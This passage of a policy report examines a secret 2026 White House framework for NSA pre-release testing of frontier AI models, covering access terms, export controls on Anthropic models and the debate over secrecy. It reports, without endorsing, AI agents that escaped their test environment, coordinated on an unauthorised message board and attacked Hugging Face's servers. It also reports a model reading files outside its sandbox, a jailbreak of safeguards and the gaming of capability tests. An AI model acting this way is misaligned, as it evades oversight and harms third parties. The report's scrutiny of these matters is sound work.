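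The storage provision leaves open whether the government receives a copy of the model or uses it on the developer's machines. The order refers only to "access". "Stored in high-security environments" suggests a copy, but it could equally describe a sealed-off part of a company's own data centre. The difference also matters for the logs, an issue no account addresses. If the developer keeps logs that record what testers typed as well as who they were, the NSA's classified tests could be exposed to people without clearance. If the government keeps the logs, the developer has to trust officials to report any misuse of its model.

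Various administration officials will carry out the review, with no single office or agency in charge. This is compatible with the order, under which the NSA director sets the threshold after consulting others, as long as someone has the final say on each model. A mixed group might also catch more problems, since the Treasury knows about banks and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knows about utilities. But a company would need to know who speaks for the group. When Axios reported again after the briefing, its sources still listed who reviews the models among the unanswered questions.

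### A nearly finished model

People familiar with the August 4 discussions told Axios that companies had been encouraged to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This advice may have been only spoken and not included in the framework's text. Nolan says the position was roughly the same in July.

Late submission makes technical sense because developers keep training a model and adding safeguards until shortly before launch. Tests on an early version can miss abilities that appear later, or flag faults that the developer was about to fix. But late submission also leaves less time to repair anything serious.

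The advice is also hard to reconcile with the order's timetable, under which government access can begin about two months before public release, when the model may still be some way from its final version. The developer could shorten the access window or the partners' early access, or send an updated model partway through. It is not known whether an update would restart the access window.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the briefing that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Those evaluations had dealt with models near launch. According to Forlini, officials worked with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that officials had also received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early.

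### No process for public incident reports

According to Axios' sources, the final text contains no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. Such an incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found, in an analysis that Protect Democracy cites in its complaint, that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

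A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents working on an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan's summary of an account of their conference talk. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breaches by their models during safety testing that summer. An incident process would let officials and other developers learn about problems in the months before a model is ready for submission.

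The agencies broke no instruction by leaving out an incident process. Section 3 of the June order doesn't mention incidents, and the drafters finished less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They could still have added one or asked for more time.

Axios' sources said only that there is no public process, so the framework may still have companies inform officials privately. Some incidents might also go to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under another section of the order. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators cannot know whether GOLD EAGLE accepts such reports, or whether the framework tests for the behaviour seen at Hugging Face.

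Other rules fill little of the gap. Axios reports that Congress has not legislated on AI incidents and that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. The public knows what it does about the Hugging Face attack largely because OpenAI chose to publish a 37-page report and invite METR and Redwood in. Both reports came out on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI's response was creditable, but the next company to have an accident could choose not to disclose it.

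### Terms that no report describes

The June order required a framework through which developers could ask for a determination, give access under suitable protections and help choose trusted partners. Reporters have learned little about any of these. The order does not cover what happens after a bad result or how disputes are resolved, though a working procedure needs to cover both.

Nobody has described how a developer requests a determination. Axios' sources listed "how to engage the government" among the open questions well after the briefing. A developer would want to know which office to contact, what to send, how soon an answer will come, and whether it will be just a yes or no or include test results. Under the order, officials share test results only "as appropriate".

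Almost as little is known about the confidentiality terms. The order calls for requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The leaked provisions on storage, logs and employees deal with cybersecurity and insider risk, but nothing is known about the other four. The terms on use may be the most important, because they would determine whether the NSA may only test a model's hacking skills or may also use them. We also don't know whether the government must delete any copy of a model after 30 days, or whether a developer may publish the outcome. Axios reports that the government reviews models under "agreed-upon security terms", which might mean that each company negotiates its own.

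More is known about trusted partners, from the October index. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the index's 30 records are messages telling AI companies which partners officials have cleared, the latest dated September 17. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD, so it seems that a developer sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the names they accept. The earliest message went out on June 25, the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but Bot Mutiny doesn't name the recipients in its summary.

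If selection starts from customer lists, an organisation that buys nothing from a leading developer may never be considered. In another section of the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. Many of these organisations are unlikely to be on such a list.

The criteria for accepting or refusing a name remain unknown. No public rule would prevent an administration from clearing the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing its Democratic counterpart, a hypothetical raised by the Center for American Progress. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The July negotiations were meant to clarify who could have new models, as The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) also relayed. But in mid-October,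 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still counted it an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

No source has described what happens when reviewers find something alarming. Officials might ask for stronger safeguards, a later launch or a longer period of access for trusted partners only, or they might pass on their findings and let the developer decide. Under the order, Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a licensing requirement, so the framework is unlikely to include a formal veto. A written list of possible requests would still help a company decide whether to submit a model.

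Disputes could arise over whether a model is covered, whether a proposed partner is acceptable or whether a tester misused the access. A developer that disagreed with the NSA about the threshold might never have seen the test. The order creates no right to sue, so any right to appeal would have to come from the framework, a separate agreement or another law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. Until Congress does, or someone publishes the text, a developer that never saw the framework can find out whether it provides for an appeal only by asking the officials who run the review.

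## Is the August framework in effect, and how voluntary is it in practice?

Officials finished the August framework and presented it to companies, but nobody has publicly given a start date or named a model that went through it. The most likely first case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that the administration reviewed Astra, but not that it used the August framework. Most of the evidence on whether companies can really refuse comes from June and July, before the framework was written, when the government restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

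### Four dates that reports run together

A binding federal rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after an agency publishes it, but a voluntary framework doesn't need an effective date. It starts to matter when officials are ready to accept a model and a developer gives them one. Press coverage tends to confuse that moment with three earlier ones.

| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials finish the text | By August 1 | A White House official's statement; a withheld file dated July 31 |
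| Officials present it to companies | August 4 | Several outlets' accounts of the briefing |
| A company agrees to take part | Unknown | Conflicting reports |
| Officials first review a model under it | Unknown, possibly August | Altman's remarks about Astra |

Fortune (2026) and Campus Technology disagree on whether companies agreed, but both may be right, since the companies could have voiced support without signing anything. Axios described the meetings as staff-level, and employees at such meetings often can't commit their company to anything.

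On September 9 a White House official told Axios that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework". That could mean that reviews had not begun, or that officials were adjusting a procedure already in use. The index of withheld records shows that officials were carrying out one part of the procedure, clearing trusted partners, which they began five weeks before they had a finished text and continued for at least six weeks afterwards.

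Officials reportedly planned a public event for later in August that might have settled the start date, but it is unclear whether it took place. Forlini wrote only that people at the briefing raised the idea. Altman appeared with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on September 2, but at a G20 meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the June order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

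On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. These controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and US rules can also treat giving it to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic received roughly 90 minutes' notice.

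The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

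If those tests were sound, the government had used one of its strongest powers over a bypass that gave attackers almost nothing new. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a minor problem is enough to trigger an intervention. But this is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had concerns they didn't share.

The government let Anthropic restore access to its models in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have access to Mythos 5.

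In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government "expanded early access" to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials would be able to test the model and its safeguards before broad release, working alongside Anthropic's technical staff. The company also promised computing power for government research. The promises came on the day the controls ended, which suggests a bargain, but Anthropic says they partly describe existing practice, and it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. They also came a month before the August framework was finished, so they can't count as acceptance of its terms, though they deal with many of the same matters.

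### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, and the source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

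OpenAI complied reluctantly. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Yet the company described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026).

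OpenAI accepted the limit voluntarily, but not under the June order's framework. Its executives said in a June 26 briefing that no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The company agreed to the limit as a "short-term step" because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 launched on July 9, 13 days after the preview. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

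This seems right as a statement of law, since no statute made OpenAI wait. It is harder to reconcile with what Lutnick reportedly wanted, or with OpenAI's change of plan. But Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole reason it cooperated. Fear better explains why OpenAI accepted the restriction on customers, the one thing it clearly didn't want.

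Google's early access for 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on July 21, seems to have been less contentious. Forlini reported no request to delay or limit that model.

### Astra and later releases

In an interview at the G20 meeting for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the Astra review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not say who tested the model or for how long. He also said that working with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important. This hints at CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, but he was talking about the future.

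The dates leave little room for a full review under the August framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get it within days. If those organisations were the first trusted partners and got the model on September 3, a 30-day access window would have had to open on August 4, the day of the briefing. More likely, the review was shorter, or it began under the earlier arrangements and continued under the new ones.

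CAISI also has its own testing agreements, including those it signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The same officials could run the same tests under those agreements or the August framework, and only the paperwork would show which applied.

| Model | Body that examined it | Known timing | Link to the August framework |
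|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI tested the safeguards | After release, between June 12 and June 30 | None; the text did not exist |
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI | Before the July 9 launch; length not given | None; the text did not exist |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Not named | Before release; length not given | None; the text did not exist |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not named | Before September 3; length not given | Possible but unconfirmed |

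OpenAI's own publications add little about the government's part. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and it restarted one large training run only on August 28. *Path to Astra* does not mention a US government review, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published at launch that also opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

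That omission is surprising because Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. If any model crosses the NSA's classified threshold, Astra should. Altman's interview shows that a review did take place, so a developer's failure to mention one in a safety summary is poor evidence that none happened.

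The absence of government reports is no better as evidence, because officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Outside testing doesn't by itself show government involvement either. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The partner could be a government body or a private testing firm.

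The companies' past behaviour is some evidence, but not proof, of how they handled the models that followed. Anthropic's June promise gives some reason to expect that officials saw Claude Fable 5.2 early. OpenAI had little reason to skip a review of GPT-6.2 Astra after accepting one for its predecessor. Google's handling of 3.5 Flash Cyber is a weaker precedent for Gemini 4, because a company may treat a model built for cybersecurity differently from its main product.

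### A licence in all but name?

People who disagree about most AI policy have described the scheme as disguised licensing. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Adam Conner makes the fullest case, in a piece for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He also used the phrase in a Lawfare headline in October, so the two pieces represent one person's view.

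Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps let the government set the standards, decide who gets models early and influence when the public gets them. Two weeks after the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request. Conner calls the controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

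The word "licence" is almost literally correct for Anthropic's situation in June. The company could not offer its models normally until the government agreed, and it called the decision on Mythos 5 an "approval". But the Commerce Department was using export law, which the June order's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't cover.

GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI faced a request but no known legal restriction. There is no public sign that officials delayed Astra. OpenAI restricted access to that model's most advanced cyber capabilities but presented this as its own safety decision. The licensing argument therefore depends heavily on events in June. The Foundation for American Innovation published its post before Fable 5 came back and before GPT-5.6 launched, and Thierer was predicting what the administration would do with a text it had just shown to companies.

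The comparison with licensing fits early access better than public release. Constantin (2026) reported on July 18, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The withheld messages clearing trusted partners also suggest that officials control early access. A hospital that wants a powerful model before attackers get it might well need an official's approval, even if the developer is free to release that model to everyone a month later.

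Just Security argues that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to run a formal licensing scheme without plausible backing in a statute. An informal request is harder to challenge because it leaves a judge with little to strike down, and a company that has agreed to one is unlikely to sue.

### What officials can do to a company that refuses

Export controls are a broad threat because any developer that serves customers over the internet could, like Anthropic, have trouble checking their nationality. An order that covers only foreigners can therefore make a product unavailable to everyone within hours. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects industry compliance with the June order.

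Government contracts give officials another way to pressure developers. Since February the Pentagon has been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems. The Center for American Progress ties the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems. The dispute shows how far officials will go against a developer they have fallen out with, but it began before the Mythos announcement and the June order, so it isn't evidence that developers lose contracts by refusing a model review.

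The prospect of government contracts can also make a company willing to participate. In his June 5 memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that hopes to sell to those agencies has a good commercial reason to let the NSA test its model, though most people wouldn't call that coercion.

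Not every use of these powers is an abuse. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But developers can't tell in advance what will provoke such action. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A published framework could have reduced this uncertainty, at least for developers outside the briefing.

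### Telling willingness from pressure

Companies may cooperate willingly or out of fear, so participation alone reveals very little about how voluntary the framework is. Some cooperation is clearly genuine, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone used export controls against a released model. But companies have also gone further, such as by postponing a launch or letting officials choose their first customers, and that behaviour needs explaining.

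The Supreme Court had to draw a similar line in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), where a New York official was accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The test was whether a reasonable listener would take the official's words as a threat of government action. Courts look at the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. The case concerned free speech and would not directly govern a dispute about AI testing, but the same questions are useful for judging whether that testing is voluntary.

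For GPT-5.6, the government plainly had the power and had used it on a competitor two weeks earlier. Altman's public comments show annoyance but not fear. Nobody has published the messages in which officials made the request, so it isn't known what tone they took or whether they mentioned consequences. The messages would be better evidence than any later statement from either side, since both now have reasons to call the process voluntary.

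Internal launch plans would also help, if they were written before officials asked for anything. If a company's own safety team had already scheduled a staged release, the government's request changed little. OpenAI says it had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, so in that case the request mattered. For Astra, the company attributes the delays to its own safety work, which its dated training records could confirm.

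The best evidence of whether the framework is voluntary in practice would be the government's response to a developer that refused to take part. If a developer released a model about as capable as Astra without offering it for review, and then kept its contracts and faced no export controls, that would support the White House's claim that the framework is voluntary more than favorable interviews could. If officials instead acted against the developer within days, over a flaw they had tolerated in a reviewed model, the critics would have strong evidence that it is not. No such refusal is publicly known, but one could have happened without outsiders noticing, because the government publishes no list of participants and a developer that declined would look much like one that took part and kept quiet.

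## Do the reasons for withholding the framework hold up?

The government has a good case for keeping its cyber tests secret, but its case for withholding the procedure around them is weak. The August framework appears to be mostly procedure, so most of it could probably be published. Officials have never defended the secrecy in detail, so the best arguments for it come from others, including some of the policy's critics.

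### What officials have said

The fullest public explanation is still the August 3 remark that the White House need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the White House is withholding this document. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported the next day that it would not publish the framework, and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

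Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came a little closer to giving a reason that week at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He said the government wanted defenders to have the technology quickly, but that there were "obviously specific security concerns" and that industry had been "very sensitive to this as well" (CyberScoop, 2026). He was describing the June order as a whole, so this is only a hint about the framework. Cairncross also cited national security when he told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). However, test results are more sensitive than a procedure, so a reason for withholding results doesn't automatically justify withholding the framework.

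In October the government gave Protect Democracy its legal grounds for withholding the records. Those grounds address what the law allows it to withhold, not whether it should.

### The best case for secrecy

A developer that knows the test can train its model to score low, which it would usually want because crossing the threshold brings a review and perhaps a delay. Suppose the classified benchmark had 200 hacking tasks and the framework covered any model that solved at least 120. A developer that had the tasks could train its model to fail half of them while leaving its general skill intact. Known tasks could also enter the training data by accident, and a model may then solve them from memory and look more dangerous than it is.

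This is a strong reason to hide the 200 tasks but a much weaker one to hide the number 120. A developer that can't see the tasks has no easy way to score below 120 except by making its model worse at hacking in general, and officials would presumably welcome that.

Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict, but it kept the emissions limits public. NIST may be doing something similar with AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a programme NIST announced in July will grade models on "exclusive data", which presumably means data that developers have not seen.

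Secrecy also keeps adversaries from learning what the government can detect. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, firmly opposes the June order but accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classifying the benchmark has this benefit. Campus Technology adds that detailed offensive benchmarks could show malicious actors how to improve their own systems. Both points are about the tests rather than the framework. The framework might contain a few passages that would help a spy, such as those describing where officials store a model and how they log access to it, but officials could black those out and release the rest.

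The third argument is that companies share more in confidence. A developer might well hold back details of its architecture, or of a flaw in its safeguards, if it expected them to appear in the press. But this is a reason to protect what companies submit, not a reason to withhold the rules for submitting it. US bank regulators give each bank a confidential rating and forbid the bank to disclose it, but they publish the rating criteria and the examiners' manuals. A company worried about leaks might even prefer a public promise of confidentiality, since officials would find it harder to break.

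Finally, officials can revise an unpublished text more quickly. Some of the companies at the August briefing understood that the framework would keep changing with the technology. Semafor's *Reed's view* made the most sympathetic version of this argument, saying that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" and comparing AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s. If the rules are that unsettled, a published version might be out of date within weeks, and companies might treat it as a commitment.

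Even so, officials could publish a first version and revise it later. The framework is probably exempt from notice and comment, so a revision would take little more than uploading a new file. The main drawback is political, because each change would attract headlines and lobbying. But secrecy hasn't prevented lobbying. Trump withdrew the May order, apparently under pressure from technology executives, before the public had seen it. And when officials revise the framework privately, companies without a copy can't tell what has changed.

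Officials could also argue, though they have not done so in public, that voluntary standards tend to become obligations once they are published. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, gave companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Cairncross said the administration had tried to keep the June order from being regulatory, and an official with that aim might prefer a text that no legislature can copy. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to every voluntary standard the government has published.

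### Objections to a private rulebook

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", as Forlini reported. His complaint depends on the rules being both secret and voluntary. A company that breaks a mandatory rule risks a penalty, and one that ignores a published voluntary code at least risks embarrassment. A company that ignores a secret voluntary code risks neither, unless officials punish it in some other way. This secrecy is also harder to defend than that of a confidential business contract, because a contract mainly affects the people who sign it, whereas a careless model review could affect anyone whose hospital or bank gets attacked.

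Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues in the group's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that a rulebook can restrain AI companies only if people outside them know the rules. He draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules but not the findings, which bank examiners also keep confidential.

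Adam Thierer, the R Street critic of disguised licensing, expects the scheme to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, in a remark Nolan also quoted. Secrecy matters most to the charge of arbitrariness. If officials ask one developer for three extra weeks and another for none, the first has no clause to cite and may never learn how the second was treated. Publishing the framework would do less to reduce the burden. It might even entrench the scheme by giving officials a standard they could later make compulsory, which makes publication a risk for free-market critics.

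Companies that were not briefed on the framework can't judge whether to join. Before handing over its most valuable product, a developer would want its lawyers to read the clauses on intellectual property and on what the NSA may do with the model. Officials could solve this without publishing the framework by giving a copy to any developer that signs a nondisclosure agreement. They may already have done so for some, since they say they are talking to many companies. But there is no public notice that small developers can ask for a copy.

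The companies that officials briefed gain an advantage over the rest, as Stan argued in The Next Web. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* grants that the administration means well but calls the result "the worst of both worlds" because it combines vague rules with favouritism. Briefed companies can plan their launches around the review. They can also nominate their own customers for early access, which is a useful benefit to offer.

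The size of the briefed companies' advantage is hard to judge. They also bear the burden of the review, while a developer outside the scheme can launch when it likes. Nobody has publicly identified a sale or an investment that a smaller company lost because of the framework.

The Center for American Progress worries about deliberate abuse. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who delays one company's model but lets through a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Secrecy makes such favouritism hard to detect and hard to disprove. If a company whose model was delayed accused an honest official of bias, the official would have no published criteria to cite in defence.

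Hickok raises two objections that have little to do with competition. The first is that the June order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. Officials could deal with much of this in private, since congressional committees regularly receive classified reports. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. The order doesn't create such a certificate, but American developers sell abroad, and a foreign ministry buying a model may reasonably wonder what US intelligence did with it during the access window. If the terms were published, the ministry could at least see what the NSA had agreed to.

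### The September letter

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter, which appears in full in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The signatories concede that confidentiality or national security may justify withholding some portions of the framework, but say the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The concession makes the letter harder to dismiss, because an official can't answer it by pointing to the classified benchmark. But the signatories don't cite a law for this duty or define precisely what it covers. "Standards" could include the threshold, and "operational details" could include where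 the government keeps a model.

They also overstate two points, though neither weakens their request. They write that the framework carries the power to deny or restrict public access, but the June order gives officials no such power. Rocco's press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, calls the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment, which leaves out CAISI's testing agreements.

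Their best argument is that members of Congress who haven't read the framework can't tell whether to write it into law, amend it or replace it. Lawmakers are considering bills that would make an NSA review mandatory or put frontier AI under a civilian agency. The coalition sent copies to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, as well as to Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Several senators had already written to the administration with their own questions, according to the Center for American Progress.

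As Gold noted, the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute signed alongside consumer groups such as Public Citizen. The Center for American Progress also signed. These groups disagree about how far the government should regulate AI, so a shared view of regulation can't explain why they all support publication. None of the leading AI developers signed.

### Testing the case part by part

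The arguments for secrecy are strong for some parts of the arrangement and barely apply to others. Officials have withheld the framework's text, the classified benchmark and the list of participants, so the table covers all three.

| Part | What publication would reveal | What secrecy costs | Is secrecy justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | In words, the kind of hacking skill that worries officials; as a score, how far a model can go before review | Developers can't plan, and outsiders can't tell if officials move the line for one company | Perhaps for the score, hardly for a description |
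| Test items | The tasks, and therefore which attacks officials know how to look for | Outside experts can't spot a bad or outdated test | Yes |
| Definition of a covered model | Little that attendees haven't already told reporters | Companies have to guess whether to come forward | No |
| Steps and time limits | Which office to contact and how long each stage takes | Companies can't schedule launches, and nobody can tell when officials run late | No, except for storage and security details |
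| Criteria for trusted partners | What a hospital or utility must show to qualify | Applicants can't prepare, and favouritism is hard to detect | No |
| List of participants | Which developers take part, and which partners have a powerful model early | Customers can't tell who declined a review | Not for developers; often for partners |
| Results | In detail, a model's most dangerous skills; in summary, whether a review took place and raised concerns | The public has to rely on the developer's account | Yes for the details, at least for a time; no for a summary |

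Whether to publish the threshold is a close call. A score means little to anyone who can't see the test, but a hostile government with similar tests might learn something from it. Describing the threshold in words would carry less risk. Officials could say, for example, that the framework covers models able to break into well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI already publishes the definition of its "Critical" cyber level, and nobody seems to think this has helped attackers.

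Partners' names deserve more protection than developers' names. A list of utilities that hold an unreleased hacking model would interest thieves, and the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. The government could instead publish the number of partners in each sector. A count of 40 banks and no rural hospitals, for example, would show where access was going without identifying targets.

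Detailed results may need to stay secret only until the developer has fixed any problem they reveal. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and something similar could work for AI models. A government body can also report on cyber ability without releasing sensitive tests, as CAISI did in September 2025 when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included their performance on cyber tasks. Hickok sees the later instruction to stop such reports as a sign that the secrecy in the June order will spread.

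### A precedent in software flaws

The US government has had much the same argument before, about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency such as the NSA finds an unknown flaw in commercial software, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Officials from several agencies decide which to do by weighing the interests at stake, which they call equities. Like the August framework, the process concerns hacking ability and gives the NSA a central role.

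The policy was secret for years, although officials sometimes discussed it in public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records under FOIA on May 6, 2014, and sued the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on July 1. According to EFF, the government first replied that the process was too secret to release even a word. After more than a year of litigation, the government released a version with large sections blacked out. The redactions covered the specific steps that agencies go through, according to Threatpost.

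The government had also removed every reference to "offensive" use of software flaws, claiming that even admitting such use would damage national security. EFF responded with a brief containing extensive evidence that officials had already admitted it. In January 2016 the government relented and released a largely unredacted text.

Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the government to keep the rest secret. By then only one document was still in dispute, according to the court's order in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. National Security Agency et al*. Seeborg read it in private and found that officials had never revealed the blacked-out passages, Courthouse News reported. He also let the NSA conceal the names of small government units that took part. The material he protected was a small fraction of what the government had originally withheld.

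In November 2017 the first Trump administration went further and published a new charter for the process. According to Gizmodo, the charter named the agencies on the review board, gave them five days to deliberate and listed the questions they had to consider, such as how likely attackers were to exploit a flaw. It also provided for an annual report with an unclassified summary, according to a law firm's note, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

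Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had roughly the job that Cairncross has now. He wrote that "improved transparency is critical" in a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. He made the members, criteria and procedure public but kept many of the specific flaws classified. He opposed revealing every flaw, which he called "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", and told reporters that the government had already given up "some really exquisite capabilities" to make systems secure, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). No official is known to have blamed the charter for any loss since then.

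The comparison is imperfect because the process deals mainly with the government's own discoveries, so it involves fewer trade secrets than a review of a company's unreleased model. But companies' trade secrets would be in the material they submit, and officials could publish the August framework without releasing any of that material.

The precedent is less encouraging about timing. The charter came out three and a half years after EFF's request, and the public saw no annual figures until early 2025. If the August framework took as long as the charter, the public would read it in early 2030. Frontier models change much faster than that, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in eight weeks.

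### Outside assessors for the secret parts

Even if officials published the procedure, outsiders still couldn't check the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in August that the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details about AI safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. As a general remedy, it proposes that third parties get deep, secure access to the private information and use it to verify developers' claims.

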